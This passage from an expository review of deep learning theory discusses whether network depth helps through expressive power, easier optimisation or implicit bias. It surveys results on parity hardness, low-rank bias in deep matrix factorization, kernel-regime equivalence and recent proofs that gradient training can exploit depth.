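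The theorem is about classes of targets, since an algorithm can "learn" any single target by always returning it. A statistical-query algorithm can learn a class at least slightly better than guessing, with polynomially many queries, if and only if some kernel method of polynomial size can weakly approximate the class. A kernel method has a fixed list of features and learns only their weights. A deep network can also learn the features, but if no fixed list of polynomial size works for a class, the theorem shows that training the network with polynomially many statistical queries can't do even slightly better than guessing.

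The standard example is a label that is the parity of some unknown subset of $n$ bits. There are $2^n$ possible subsets, and the parities of any two agree on exactly half of all inputs. A single query can therefore correlate with only a few of these parities. With a tolerance of 0.001, each answer rules out at most a million subsets. For 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ subsets, so a learner may need around $10^{24}$ queries.

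A shallow network can compute the parity of $n$ bits with about $n$ units, so a lack of depth doesn't cause this failure. Nor does a lack of information, because a learner that looks at individual examples can treat them as linear equations modulo 2 and find the subset from a number of examples proportional to $n$.

The statistical-query argument has two gaps. It allows worst-case errors in the answers, and it shows only that for each algorithm some parity is hard, not that any particular parity is. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) closes both gaps for shallow ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with random noise. It proves that the network learns essentially nothing about any given parity, including the parity of all the bits, unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of bits in the parity. The proof uses a simplified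 loss, and its constants are large. With 3,000 inputs, 3,000 units, a noise level of 1 and a million steps, it applies only to parities of about 2,300 bits or more, though in practice training fails on far smaller ones.

Such results cannot hold for every kind of gradient training. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proved that gradient descent with a little noise cannot learn parities in polynomial time. But according to Malach and colleagues, it also showed that training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Shoshani and Shamir point out that this requires a contrived network whose starting weights in effect contain a program for solving the equations.

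Parity separates shallow networks from kernel methods but doesn't show a benefit of depth, so Malach and colleagues constructed a related class that does. Each input is two lists of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of positions where both lists have a 1, within an unknown subset of positions, is odd or even. Three-layer networks of polynomial size can compute every function in this class. Two-layer networks of polynomial size cannot even weakly approximate the functions whose subset contains a fixed fraction of the positions, and no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the class. Unlike the theorem about gradient descent, this result doesn't depend on steep functions or enormous widths. Malach and colleagues conjecture that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn any rich enough class that shallow networks cannot weakly approximate.

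### Random deep networks as targets

A deep network with random weights is, by construction, another function that deep networks can express. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) asked whether a second network could learn this function from examples.

In the theoretical version by Das and colleagues, every unit outputs +1 or −1. If two inputs to a layer have an overlap of $c$ (1 for identical inputs, 0 for unrelated ones), their average overlap after the layer is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c)$. An overlap of 0.99 falls to about 0.91, 0.73 and 0.52 over the first three layers, and to about 0.02 after ten, so similar inputs end up with unrelated labels. Das and colleagues proved that the number of statistical queries needed to do clearly better than guessing grows exponentially with depth.

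Agarwal and colleagues later used the same effect to argue that depth makes very wide networks easier to train, and they also discuss this hardness result. The two findings are compatible. Pulling inputs apart makes any labels easier to fit, but labels produced this way give a learner almost nothing to generalise from.

Das and colleagues also trained student networks on 10 million examples labelled by random networks with 2 to 20 layers of 50 units. The students had at least as many layers and units as the labelling network, and could use residual connections and batch normalisation. The score measured how well a student ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was close to 1 when the labelling network had few layers and fell to 0.5 as its depth increased. With sigmoid units, the score was still 0.95 at 11 layers, then dropped sharply to 0.5.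 Larger students did not do noticeably better.

### How much can depth still add?

These results undermine one argument from representational power, that deep networks succeed in practice because shallow ones can't do the same tasks at all. If gradient descent learns a task with a deep network, and the conditions of the 2021 theorem hold, some three-layer network must already do a little better than guessing. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, doubt that separations based on approximation alone explain the practical advantage of depth, because such separations guarantee nothing about training.

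But weak approximation only requires a network to do a little better than guessing. With labels of +1 and −1, a network that answers 51% of examples correctly has a hinge loss of 0.98, which is enough. The theorem is therefore consistent with a task on which the best shallow network gets 51% right and a trained deep network gets 99%. The coarse Cantor data showed a smaller gap of this kind. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz thought real data is often similar, with shallower networks doing well and deeper ones doing better.

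Malach and colleagues noted that two-layer networks also seem able to weakly approximate the functions that Eldan and Shamir, and separately Daniely, used to separate two-layer from three-layer networks. The theorems of Malach and colleagues therefore don't rule out learning those functions. In 2021 it was an open question whether training could learn them to high accuracy. Later proofs showed that gradient-based training can learn some targets that need depth.

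None of this shows that deep networks are easier to train. The theorem about gradient descent applies to shallow and deep networks alike, and doesn't establish which would learn faster on a task both can learn. Parity fits half of the strong form of the training-ease claim, because a shallow network of modest size can compute it and standard training doesn't find the weights. But the claim also requires a deep network to succeed where the shallow one fails, and ordinary deep networks fail on parity too.

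## 2019 to 2022: networks that fit equally well but generalise differently

If a deep and a shallow network both reach a training loss of almost zero, easier optimisation can't explain why the deep one does better on new examples. In linear networks with wide enough layers, depth doesn't increase the range of functions the network can represent, so any difference must come from which of the many perfect fits training finds. Researchers call a preference among these fits implicit regularisation when it doesn't come from a term in the loss.

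### Filling in a matrix

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from a sample of its entries. An example is predicting how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. The known entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set.

Infinitely many tables agree with the known entries, so the missing ones can't be recovered unless the table has some structure. The usual assumption is that it has low rank. A matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A 100 by 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but 975 numbers are enough to describe one of rank 5.

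Arora and colleagues wrote the unknown matrix as a product $W=W_N\cdots W_1$, which is a linear network of depth $N$. Every factor was 100 by 100, so the product could have any rank. With $N=1$, the gradient for a missing entry is always zero, so the entry keeps its starting value. With two or more factors, each weight affects many entries, so training on the known entries also changes the missing ones.

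They trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4, stopping when the training loss fell below one millionth or after a million steps. When given few entries of a rank-5 or rank-10 matrix, the networks of depth 3 and 4 recovered the rest much more accurately than those of depth 2. With more entries, all the networks did well. They had the same expressive power and fitted the known entries almost perfectly, so the difference came from their inductive bias.

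### Why depth favours low rank

The strength of each pattern in a matrix is a number called a singular value, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. For a linear network of depth $N$ with balanced layers and very small steps, Arora and colleagues proved that each singular value $\sigma_r$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=-N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(W),\,u_rv_r^\top\big\rangle$$

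Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $u_rv_r^\top$ is the pattern, and the term in angle brackets measures how fast the loss would change if the pattern became stronger. The factor $\sigma_r^{2-2/N}$ comes from the rule for how added layers speed up training. It applies to each pattern separately here because balanced layers share the same singular values, as Cohen and Razin show. Weak patterns therefore grow slowly.

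Suppose two singular values both start at 0.01, and the term in brackets is always twice as large for the first as for the second. Solving the equation gives these values for the second:

| Depth | Second value when the first reaches 1 | Limit if the first keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | None |
| 2 | 0.100 | None |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.04 |

At depth 1 the second pattern ends up about half as strong as the first. At depth 4 it has hardly grown by the time the first reaches full strength. If the first pattern is enough to fit the data, training stops there, and the result is close to a matrix of rank 1. Real training doesn't follow this description exactly, because the patterns themselves also change. Still, Arora and colleagues found that the gap between strong and weak patterns widened with depth when they trained on 10,000 real film ratings.

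Depth 3's advantage over depth 2 depends partly on the size of the starting weights. Making them two or four times smaller strengthened the low-rank tendency at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depth 3. Arora and colleagues thought depth 2 might catch up, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

Arora and colleagues also tried to find a simple penalty that would have the same effect. An earlier conjecture held that depth-2 networks find the fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They proved that in one special setting networks of every depth do this, so the existing theory did not explain why depth would matter. But when few entries were known, their networks found matrices with a larger nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank. They concluded that perhaps no single norm describes what gradient descent does here.

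### Is the bias due to gradient descent or to the architecture?

The formula attributes the bias to gradient descent. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, argued that much of it is there before training starts. They measured the effective rank of a matrix, which takes the relative sizes of its singular values into account:

$$\rho=-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i,\qquad \bar\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

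Four equal singular values give ρ = 1.39. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, ρ is 0.17. To apply this measure to non-linear networks, Huh and colleagues took the last hidden layer's outputs for a set of inputs and computed the effective rank of the table of similarities between those outputs.

They drew 4,096 random settings of the weights at each of several depths from 1 to 16. The effective rank tended to fall as depth increased, with or without ReLUs. They conjecture that low-rank solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings in a deeper network, so almost any search is likely to end at one.

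To test this, they trained linear networks with five optimisers, including an evolutionary method that uses no gradients. All the networks reached zero training loss, and the deeper ones ended with a lower effective rank with every optimiser. Starting shallow networks from the low-rank weights typical of a 32-layer network did not remove the difference.

Whether the bias helped depended on the target. Huh and colleagues trained linear networks on targets of rank 4, 16 and 30, out of a possible 32. Deeper networks had a lower test loss at rank 4 but a higher one at rank 30. At ranks 4 and 16, all the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their test losses differed.

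Huh and colleagues then added linear layers to image classifiers by replacing each layer's weights with a product of several matrices. Expanding every layer of a six-layer network fourfold raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR-100. Eightfold expansion gave smaller gains. On ImageNet, the extra layers raised accuracy by 1.8 points for an eight-layer network and 0.4 points for an 18-layer residual network, but lowered it for networks with 34 or more layers.

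I am less sure that low rank explains these gains.

The extra layers reduced overfitting on CIFAR-100, which fits an explanation based on bias. But when Huh and colleagues penalised effective rank directly, accuracy did not change on CIFAR-10 and rose by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. They suggest that a penalty can't reproduce the combined effect of gradient descent and the architecture. They also reported the best test accuracy during training, which somewhat inflates every network's score.

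Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated the two causes more directly. They repeatedly drew random weights, kept only the networks that classified every training example correctly, and compared these with networks trained by gradient descent. Random guessing labels 16 two-class examples correctly once in 65,536 tries on average, so the method works only with very small training sets.

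With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the trained networks averaged 96.3% on test images and the random ones 82.8%, so gradient descent has a useful bias of its own. Extra width helped the trained networks and had little effect on the random ones, while extra depth hurt both by similar amounts. Like Huh and colleagues, Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They found that effect harmful here, but do not claim that it always is.

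### When the features stay fixed

An extremely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights can fit the data while each weight hardly changes, so its output stays close to a linear function of the weight changes. Training then amounts to a kernel method with fixed features, which are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, taken at their starting values. The neural tangent kernel for two inputs is the inner product of their features.

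Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, asked which functions such a network can learn at different depths. They took inputs of length 1 with $d$ entries and split functions into components of increasing frequency $k$, much as Fourier analysis does. For each frequency the kernel has an eigenvalue $\mu_k$, and the smaller it is, the harder that component is to learn. For fully connected ReLU networks with $L$ layers, at high frequencies,

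$$\mu_k\approx C(d,L)\,k^{-d}$$

Depth affects only the constant factor in the eigenvalues. With ten inputs, doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalue by about 1,000, whether the network has three layers or 50. A shallow network's eigenvalues decay at the same rate, except that its kernel misses either the odd or the even high frequencies, which a small change to the network fixes. Since a constant factor doesn't affect which functions belong to the kernel's class, the deep and shallow classes are essentially the same.

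This follows from how the kernel behaves for two nearly identical inputs. If their inner product is $1-t$, the kernel of a shallow ReLU network falls below its maximum by an amount proportional to $\sqrt t$. Adding another ReLU layer changes the multiplier but not the square root, which determines the decay.

Bietti and Bach checked this on real images, using 50,000 training examples. The neural tangent kernel's accuracy on MNIST stayed between 98.46% and 98.53% with two to five layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, it fell from 90.65% to 90.50% as layers were added.

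This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that depth speeds up fitting in very wide networks, since training speed can change while the class of functions stays the same. But it means that if depth lets fully connected ReLU networks learn a richer class of functions, their features must change during training, a change the kernel analysis leaves out.

In convolutional networks, however, where the wiring is local, depth can affect generalisation even with fixed features. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, computed the tangent kernel for these networks and used it to tell 250 photographs of planes from 250 of trucks. The kernel fitted the training set perfectly at every depth, but test error fell and then rose as they added layers.

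They explained this with a linear version of the network that averages over the image at the end. With no convolutional layers, its kernel depends only on the sum of all the pixels. With infinitely many, the kernel treats each pixel separately. At depths in between, it combines nearby pixels, which is more useful for recognising images.

### When more depth does not help

Ordinary residual networks showed the same U-shaped curve. Nichani and colleagues trained them on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with up to 100 layers and three different widths. All classified the training set perfectly, but beyond a certain depth the test loss rose. Making the networks wider instead of deeper lowered the test loss. Kaiming He and colleagues had earlier seen something similar to the effect of depth in their network of 1,202 layers.

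In other settings, depth makes no difference. In *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, Chatterji and Long (2023) studied linear networks that fit noisy data perfectly, with squared loss and more inputs than examples. They proved that the error caused by fitting the noise is exactly the same at every depth, and their simulations showed no benefit from extra layers.

This seems to contradict the matrix-completion results, but the tasks differ in how many outputs each example gives. Chatterji and Long's examples give every output. In that case, if the first layer starts at zero, gradient descent finds the same solution at any depth, which is the smallest weights that fit the examples. In matrix completion, each example gives only one of the 100 outputs, which leaves much more room for depth to affect the rest.

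Arora and colleagues mention another such case. Earlier work had shown that, under certain assumptions, when a linear network with a single output learns to separate two classes, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between them, however many layers the network has.

Low rank isn't unique to deep networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found low-rank weights in networks with one hidden layer. Deep linear networks also don't always reach the lowest rank that fits the data. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) notes that when training penalises large weights, plain gradient descent can get stuck at a solution whose rank is too high. Training on random batches always has some chance of jumping to a lower-rank one.

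### Experiments that report only test accuracy

Huh and colleagues' gains from adding linear layers affect how to interpret earlier comparisons that reported only test accuracy, including those by Seide and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues. Even when two networks have equal expressive power, one can be more accurate because training finds a solution that generalises better among those that fit the training data equally well, rather than because the network is easier to optimise.

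What would help a shallow network depends on why it does worse than a deep one. If it is stuck at a high training loss, it needs a better optimiser. If it already fits its training set, as the overfitting in Ba and Caruana's speech networks suggests, a better optimiser would achieve little, but more data, a different regulariser or a teacher might close the gap with deep networks. In both cases the shallow network could express a good function that training fails to find, but only the first is an optimisation problem.

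Nichani and colleagues point out that well-known studies in which accuracy keeps improving with depth did not train their networks to near-zero loss, so optimisation and expressive power may still partly explain the improvement in those studies.

A high training loss can also be ambiguous. Huh and colleagues could not get very deep linear networks to fit a target of rank 24. In one test, the loss levelled off at about 0.08 even at the best learning rate, although the network could express the target exactly. This would usually count as an optimisation error, but Huh and colleagues attribute it to the same low-rank bias that helps on simpler targets. If they are right, one property of deep networks makes some functions easier to learn and others harder to fit.

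## 2021 to 2026: proofs that gradient training can use depth

Gradient descent can't learn Telgarsky's sawtooth, even with a network deep enough to express it. To show that the extra power of deep networks matters in practice, theorists needed a target that a shallow network can't approximate well but that a deeper network can learn by gradient descent. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) gave what they believed was the first proof that such a target exists.

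### A ball and a second non-linearity

Their target outputs 1 if the input lies within a distance λ of the origin and 0 otherwise, with λ between 1 and 2. Safran and Lee's stronger network takes the output of a shallow network and clips it so that it stays between 0 and 1:

$$N(x)=\min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{r} w_j\,\mathrm{erf}(u_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big)\Big)$$

Here erf is another S-shaped curve. No weights follow the clip, so both networks have two layers of weights, but the stronger one has two non-linear steps.

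The clip makes the task much easier, because any sum that is above 1 inside the ball and below 0 outside it gives the right answer. Without the clip, the sum itself would have to stay near 1 inside, drop sharply at the surface in every direction, and stay near 0 outside.

To show that shallow networks fail, Safran and Lee used Eldan and Shamir's hard function, which consists of about $d^2$ thin shells. Each shell is a large ball minus a slightly smaller one. If shallow networks of modest size could approximate every ball, placing those networks side by side would give a modest shallow network that approximates all the shells. Eldan and Shamir had proved that no such network exists, so there must be at least one ball that modest shallow networks can't approximate.

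The same step determines how hard the function is for a shallow network to approximate. The errors on $d^2$ balls can add up, so the argument only rules out errors smaller than about $1/d^2$ per ball, or $1/d^4$ when squared. With 100 inputs, the squared error threshold is one part in 100 million, ignoring constants. A shallow network might therefore be accurate enough for most purposes.

A second result covers lower accuracy, for inputs that are the sum of two random vectors of length 1. Gradient descent takes time exponential in roughly the smaller of $d$ and $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to reduce a shallow network's squared error to some $\varepsilon$ below 1/400. A moderately wide shallow network with very large weights might reach that error, but gradient descent with stable steps can't move the weights that far in a reasonable time.

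With the clip, gradient descent reaches any desired accuracy, and the network size, number of examples and running time are all polynomial. Training changes only the output weights and leaves the hidden units with their random starting weights, so the network doesn't learn any features. The whole advantage comes from one extra non-linear step. The theorem requires at least $12{,}000^4$ hidden units, about 20 million billion, though Safran and Lee didn't try to reduce the constants. In earlier experiments by Safran and Shamir, three-layer networks learned balls better than two-layer ones with many more weights, which suggests that the effect doesn't require such large networks.

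### Training both parts of the network

*Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (Ren, Zhou and Ge, 2023) trains the lower layers too. The target function is $\max(0,\,1-\|x\|)$, which falls steadily from 1 at the origin to 0 at a distance of 1. The first part of the network reduces the input to a single number, and the second computes a function of that number.

The first part averages $\|w\|\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ over many units. If the weight vectors $w$ are spread evenly over all directions, this average depends only on the length of $x$. It also doubles when $x$ doubles, so it is a multiple of $\|x\|$. Random starting weights therefore give the network almost the right feature before training begins.

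With a finite number of units, the match is only approximate, and small errors could grow exponentially during training. Ren, Zhou and Ge ruled this out by splitting the loss into two terms. One measures how well the network would do if its first part computed an exact multiple of $\|x\|$, and the other how far that part is from doing so. Reducing either term hardly affects the other, so gradient descent can reduce both with a polynomial number of units. They had to cap the gradients because the lower bound for two-layer networks uses inputs that are sometimes extremely large.

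This network is built for targets that depend on distance. In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) showed that three-layer networks can efficiently learn targets that apply one simple function to the output of another, and do better on them than shallow networks and kernel methods. But all these proofs compare two layers with three, so they give little evidence about networks with ten or fifty layers.

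### Higher layers that repair lower ones

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, had already studied how a network with many layers might learn a target built in many steps. Their networks square each unit's input instead of applying a ReLU, so each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network can compute. One way to train such a network is from the bottom up, one layer at a time. They used this target to show what can go wrong:

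$$x_1^4+2x_2^4+0.1\,\big(x_1^4+2x_2^4+x_3^2\big)^2$$

The lower layer should learn $x_1^4+2x_2^4$, and the next layer should use the result to compute the last term. But when the lower layer trains alone, it fits the whole target as well as a polynomial of degree 4 can. It can lower the loss a little by imitating the last term, and may end up with something like

$$\big(x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2\big)^2+2x_2^4$$

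This mixes $x_3$ into a feature that should contain only $x_1$, and every later layer then builds on the mistake.

If the layers train together, the higher layer gradually learns the last term. Including $x_3$ in the lower layer then no longer reduces the loss, so gradient descent removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

They proved that the size of the error depends on how much the untrained levels contribute to the target. If three levels contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the squared error in the first level's features is on the order of 0.01 when that level trains alone, and 0.0001 once the second level is trained too.

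With this correction, a variant of gradient descent learns the targets in polynomial time, while kernel methods need a number of examples or steps that grows faster than any polynomial. The theorem requires each level to contribute much less than the one below it. It applies to a training method that adds layers in stages, with special penalties and a matrix decomposition each time a layer joins. The number of layers must also grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With base-2 logarithms, $\log\log d$ is only about 4 when $d$ is a million.

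Their experiments used more ordinary networks. In one, they trained only the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100. They then froze some of those layers and trained the rest of the network:

| Layers frozen after the first stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First 9 | 69.8% |
| First 7 | 72.3% |
| First 5 | 76.2% |
| First 3 | 78.6% |
| First 1 | 79.9% |
| None (all layers trained together) | 79.3% |

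The weights of the nine lower layers were already close to those that joint training finds, with an average correlation of about 0.97. Freezing all nine still lowered performance by 9.5 points, so the small correction they needed had a large effect.

This supports a version of the training-ease claim in which upper layers improve the weights that training finds for lower ones. Every network in the table has the same architecture, so differences in expressive power don't explain the results. But the table gives accuracy, not training loss, and Allen-Zhu and Li describe the uncorrected features as overfitted, so the benefit may be better generalisation rather than easier training. The experiment also compares two ways of training a deep network and doesn't include a shallow one.

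### Learning a grammar from the bottom up

Training one layer at a time can work when the target gives each layer a clean enough signal. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a simple kind of grammar.

A random hierarchy model generates an input by replacing a label with a group of $s$ symbols, using one of $m$ rules chosen at random. It then replaces each symbol in the same way. After $L$ rounds, the resulting $s^L$ symbols form the input, and the network has to predict the label from them. No two symbols can produce the same group, so the input always determines the label.

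The 2024 paper that introduced these models conjectured, from experiments and heuristic arguments, that a deep network needs on the order of $m^L$ examples and a shallow one $m^{s^L}$. With groups of two ($s=2$), four rules per symbol ($m=4$) and four rounds ($L=4$), the input has 16 symbols, and a deep network would need on the order of 256 examples and a shallow one 4.3 billion.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved the part about deep networks. Their network has one convolutional layer per round, and each layer processes groups of $s$ symbols. The bottom layer is trained first, to predict the label from the first group of symbols alone. It can't do this well, but it learns how probable each label is given that group.

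Those probabilities show which groups come from the same hidden symbol. Suppose the symbol A can become either "ab" or "cd". The label affects this part of the input only through A, so "ab" and "cd" give exactly the same probabilities. Groups from different symbols usually give different probabilities. The bottom layer's outputs therefore fall into clusters, one for each hidden symbol. The next layer takes these clusters as its input symbols and repeats the process.

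This also explains the number of examples needed. The label is $L$ rounds away from the input, and by the bottom layer the differences between the probabilities have shrunk to about $m^{-L/2}$. The random error in an average over $n$ examples is about $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting such differences takes on the order of $m^L$ examples.

Each layer solves an ordinary regression problem with a single best solution, so gradient descent can't get stuck. But the network's connections must match the way the grammar groups its symbols, and shallow networks are only conjectured to need vastly more examples.

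Ren, Dandi and colleagues suggest that training layer by layer works when three conditions hold. First, the final output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target, so that the bottom layers can start learning before the top ones have learned anything. Second, the network must be able to fit those lower-level parts without also fitting higher-level ones. Third, each layer must learn features that the next layer can use. Allen-Zhu and Li's targets don't meet the second condition, so the network's lower layers need correcting later.

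### Constant depth against logarithmic depth

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee published the first proof of this kind to go beyond two and three layers. It compares networks with any fixed number of layers to networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

Their inputs are all +1 or −1. With eight inputs, the target is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big[\tfrac12\,(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8)+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big]$$

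The function $f$ has four pairwise products, two fourfold products and one eightfold product. Different products are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the average of $f^2$ is the sum of the squared coefficients. The pairs contribute $4\times\frac14\times\frac13=\frac13$, the fourfold products contribute $2\times\frac12\times\frac13=\frac13$, and the eightfold product contributes the remaining $\frac13$. A network that learned only the pairs would have a mean squared error of $\frac23$.

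The candidates for the first layer are the 37 products of at most two inputs, including the constant. The average of $f(x)\,x_1x_2$ is $\frac{1}{2\sqrt3}$, or about 0.29, and the other three pairs in the formula give the same value. For every other candidate, such as $x_1x_3$, the corresponding average is zero. Training therefore keeps only the four pairs in the formula.

The second layer receives the eight inputs and the four pairs. The candidates are again products of at most two of these, 79 in all. One is $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$, whose product with the target averages about 0.41, so training keeps it. Training drops $(x_1x_2)(x_5x_6)$, whose product with the target averages zero. The third layer multiplies the two fourfold products to get the eightfold one.

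With eight inputs there are only 256 possible products, so one could check them all. With 64 inputs there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$, but training has to search only 8,129 candidates per layer. The pairings can also differ from those in the formula, and the network doesn't need to be given them in advance.

Training goes through the layers in order and, within each layer, runs gradient descent on one weight at a time, then sets the weight to zero if it is very small. This procedure also removes duplicate terms. For example, the third layer can get $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ either directly from the second layer or by multiplying two pairwise products. Once training has fitted one copy, the other can't reduce the error any further, so its weight stays at zero.

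For the lower bound, Ren, Wang and Lee showed that a low-degree polynomial can closely approximate any network with a fixed number of layers, if its activation functions are smooth and its weights are not too large. They replaced each activation function with a polynomial. Feeding one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees, but with a fixed number of layers the total degree grows only like a power of $\log d$, which is eventually far below $\sqrt d$. At least a third of the target's squared norm is in products of $\sqrt d$ or more inputs, and a polynomial of such low degree contains no such products. The root-mean-square error of the shallower network is therefore at least 1/4 for large enough $d$.

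### How much depends on the size of the weights

The lower bound covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLUs. Its limit on the weights is also very strict for any realistic number of inputs. In a shallow network, the limit allows the hidden layer's weights to double the length of a signal only when there are more than $2^{512}$ inputs.

Without those conditions, a small shallow network can compute the target exactly. A product of inputs that are all +1 or −1 is a parity, which a shallow network can compute with one hidden ReLU unit per input. Each of the target's $\log_2 d$ levels uses each of the $d$ inputs once, so the network needs $d \log_2 d$ units in total, which is 24 for eight inputs and 384 for 64. But with 64 inputs, the hidden layer stretches some signals about 37-fold, far beyond what the theorem allows.

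The deep network doesn't need such large weights. Ren, Wang and Lee showed how to convert their trained network into one with standard smooth activations that meets every limit placed on the shallower networks except the one on depth. So the theorem shows that, with small weights, a deep network can compute something a network of fixed depth can't, but it doesn't show that a shallow network would need to be enormous.

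The learning guarantee also does not cover the usual training method, which updates all the layers together. Ren, Wang and Lee name ordinary end-to-end training as an important next step. The number of examples is polynomial but large. With 64 input variables, and ignoring constants, the guarantee requires more than $10^{22}$ examples per layer, more than the number of possible inputs. With 128 variables, it requires about $10^{26}$, compared with $3\times10^{38}$ possible inputs. These figures are only known to be sufficient, and training may need far fewer examples.

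### Labels for every level

The July target has only $\log_2 d$ levels. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved that residual networks can learn much deeper hierarchies if the training data includes labels for every level.

In these models each example has many labels. The simplest ones are easy to compute from the input, and each of the others is a simple function of labels at the level below. For photographs, the lowest labels might describe the colour of a pixel, the next ones curved lines or dark regions, and later ones leaves or rectangles. The network isn't given the level of each label.

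Training again goes one layer at a time. Every residual layer starts out copying its input, so untrained layers have no effect. Each layer contains random hidden units, and training sets only the weights that combine them. Finding those weights is a problem with a single best solution.

The first layer learns the lowest labels, but its outputs may have the right sign without being close to +1 or −1, so the next level can't yet build on them reliably. Further layers push the outputs closer to the correct values before the network moves up a level. For a million examples, the theorem requires about 510 layers for each level of the hierarchy, even with the most favourable constants.

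Earlier proofs covered only targets that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. Daniely's method works for hierarchies whose depth grows polynomially, and for any circuit of polynomial size, one can construct a hierarchy that includes the circuit's output as one of its labels. This is true even of circuits that compute cryptographic functions, which are probably impossible to learn from their final outputs alone. The method can learn them because it also trains on the hierarchy's intermediate labels.

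Daniely argues that people supply such labels without meaning to. In a simplified model, the brain is a circuit, and each label is a majority vote among a few randomly chosen neurons. With enough of these labels at each level, the whole task almost certainly forms a hierarchy that a residual network can learn. The internet may have provided such labels for language models, ranging from very simple to very complex. This is a hypothesis about real data. The theorem also assumes that every training example comes with all its labels, though Daniely notes that real examples usually come with just one.

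### Why gradient descent can learn these targets

All these results are compatible with the 2021 theorem that gradient descent fails at any depth when three-layer networks can't do even slightly better than guessing. A network with few layers can partly fit the new targets by fitting their lower levels.

In the July target, each level carries an equal share of the squared norm, so the pairwise products carry $1/\log_2 d$ of it. With 1,024 inputs that is a tenth. A fixed list of all the pairs is enough to capture this share, so even a kernel method gets a partial fit. As the number of inputs grows, the share shrinks much more slowly than one over a polynomial, so it easily meets the standard for weak approximation. (The 2021 results concern labels of +1 and −1, so the comparison is only an analogy.)

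Training depends on the target's lower levels. If the eight-input target loses its pairwise and fourfold products, only $x_1x_2\cdots x_8$ is left. With many inputs, the same change leaves only the parity of all the inputs, which ordinary training can't learn at any depth. The deep network could still express this target just as easily, but the product of any two inputs would have zero correlation with it, so the first layer would learn nothing that later layers could use.

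A shallow network can also partly fit the ball. Safran and Lee note that on bounded inputs, it can approximate the ball to any fixed accuracy with a width polynomial in $d$, although the required width grows exponentially as the accuracy improves.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in real images. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of photographs correctly, while adding an eighth layer to a seven-layer network raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also cite earlier experiments in which deep networks failed to learn hierarchical targets whose higher levels contributed as much as the lower ones. But at least one training method can learn the July target, whose levels all contribute equally.

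### Power and training together

These proofs make it hard to treat power and ease of training as competing explanations, because the deep network relies on both to learn the July target. It can represent the fourfold products partly because its intermediate layers hold the pairwise products from which they are built. It can be trained to find them because each search is small, although the search would never start without the lower-level terms.

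In this sense depth makes training easier, because it divides one infeasibly large search into several small ones. Most of these methods train one layer at a time, and each layer's problem is about as hard as training a single layer of weights. This fits Ba and Caruana's suggestion that deep architectures suit current training procedures, though the procedures in the proofs are simpler than the ones people use.

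The ball counts against the strong form of the training-ease claim when the required accuracy is very high, because no shallow network of reasonable size is accurate enough, whatever its weights. The July target is more favourable to the strong form. A shallow network with $d\log_2 d$ units can compute it exactly, but training would probably struggle to find the large and precisely arranged weights this requires. Ren, Wang and Lee do not prove that training fails on the shallow network or that ordinary training succeeds on the deep one, and both proofs would be needed to make the target a real example of the strong form.

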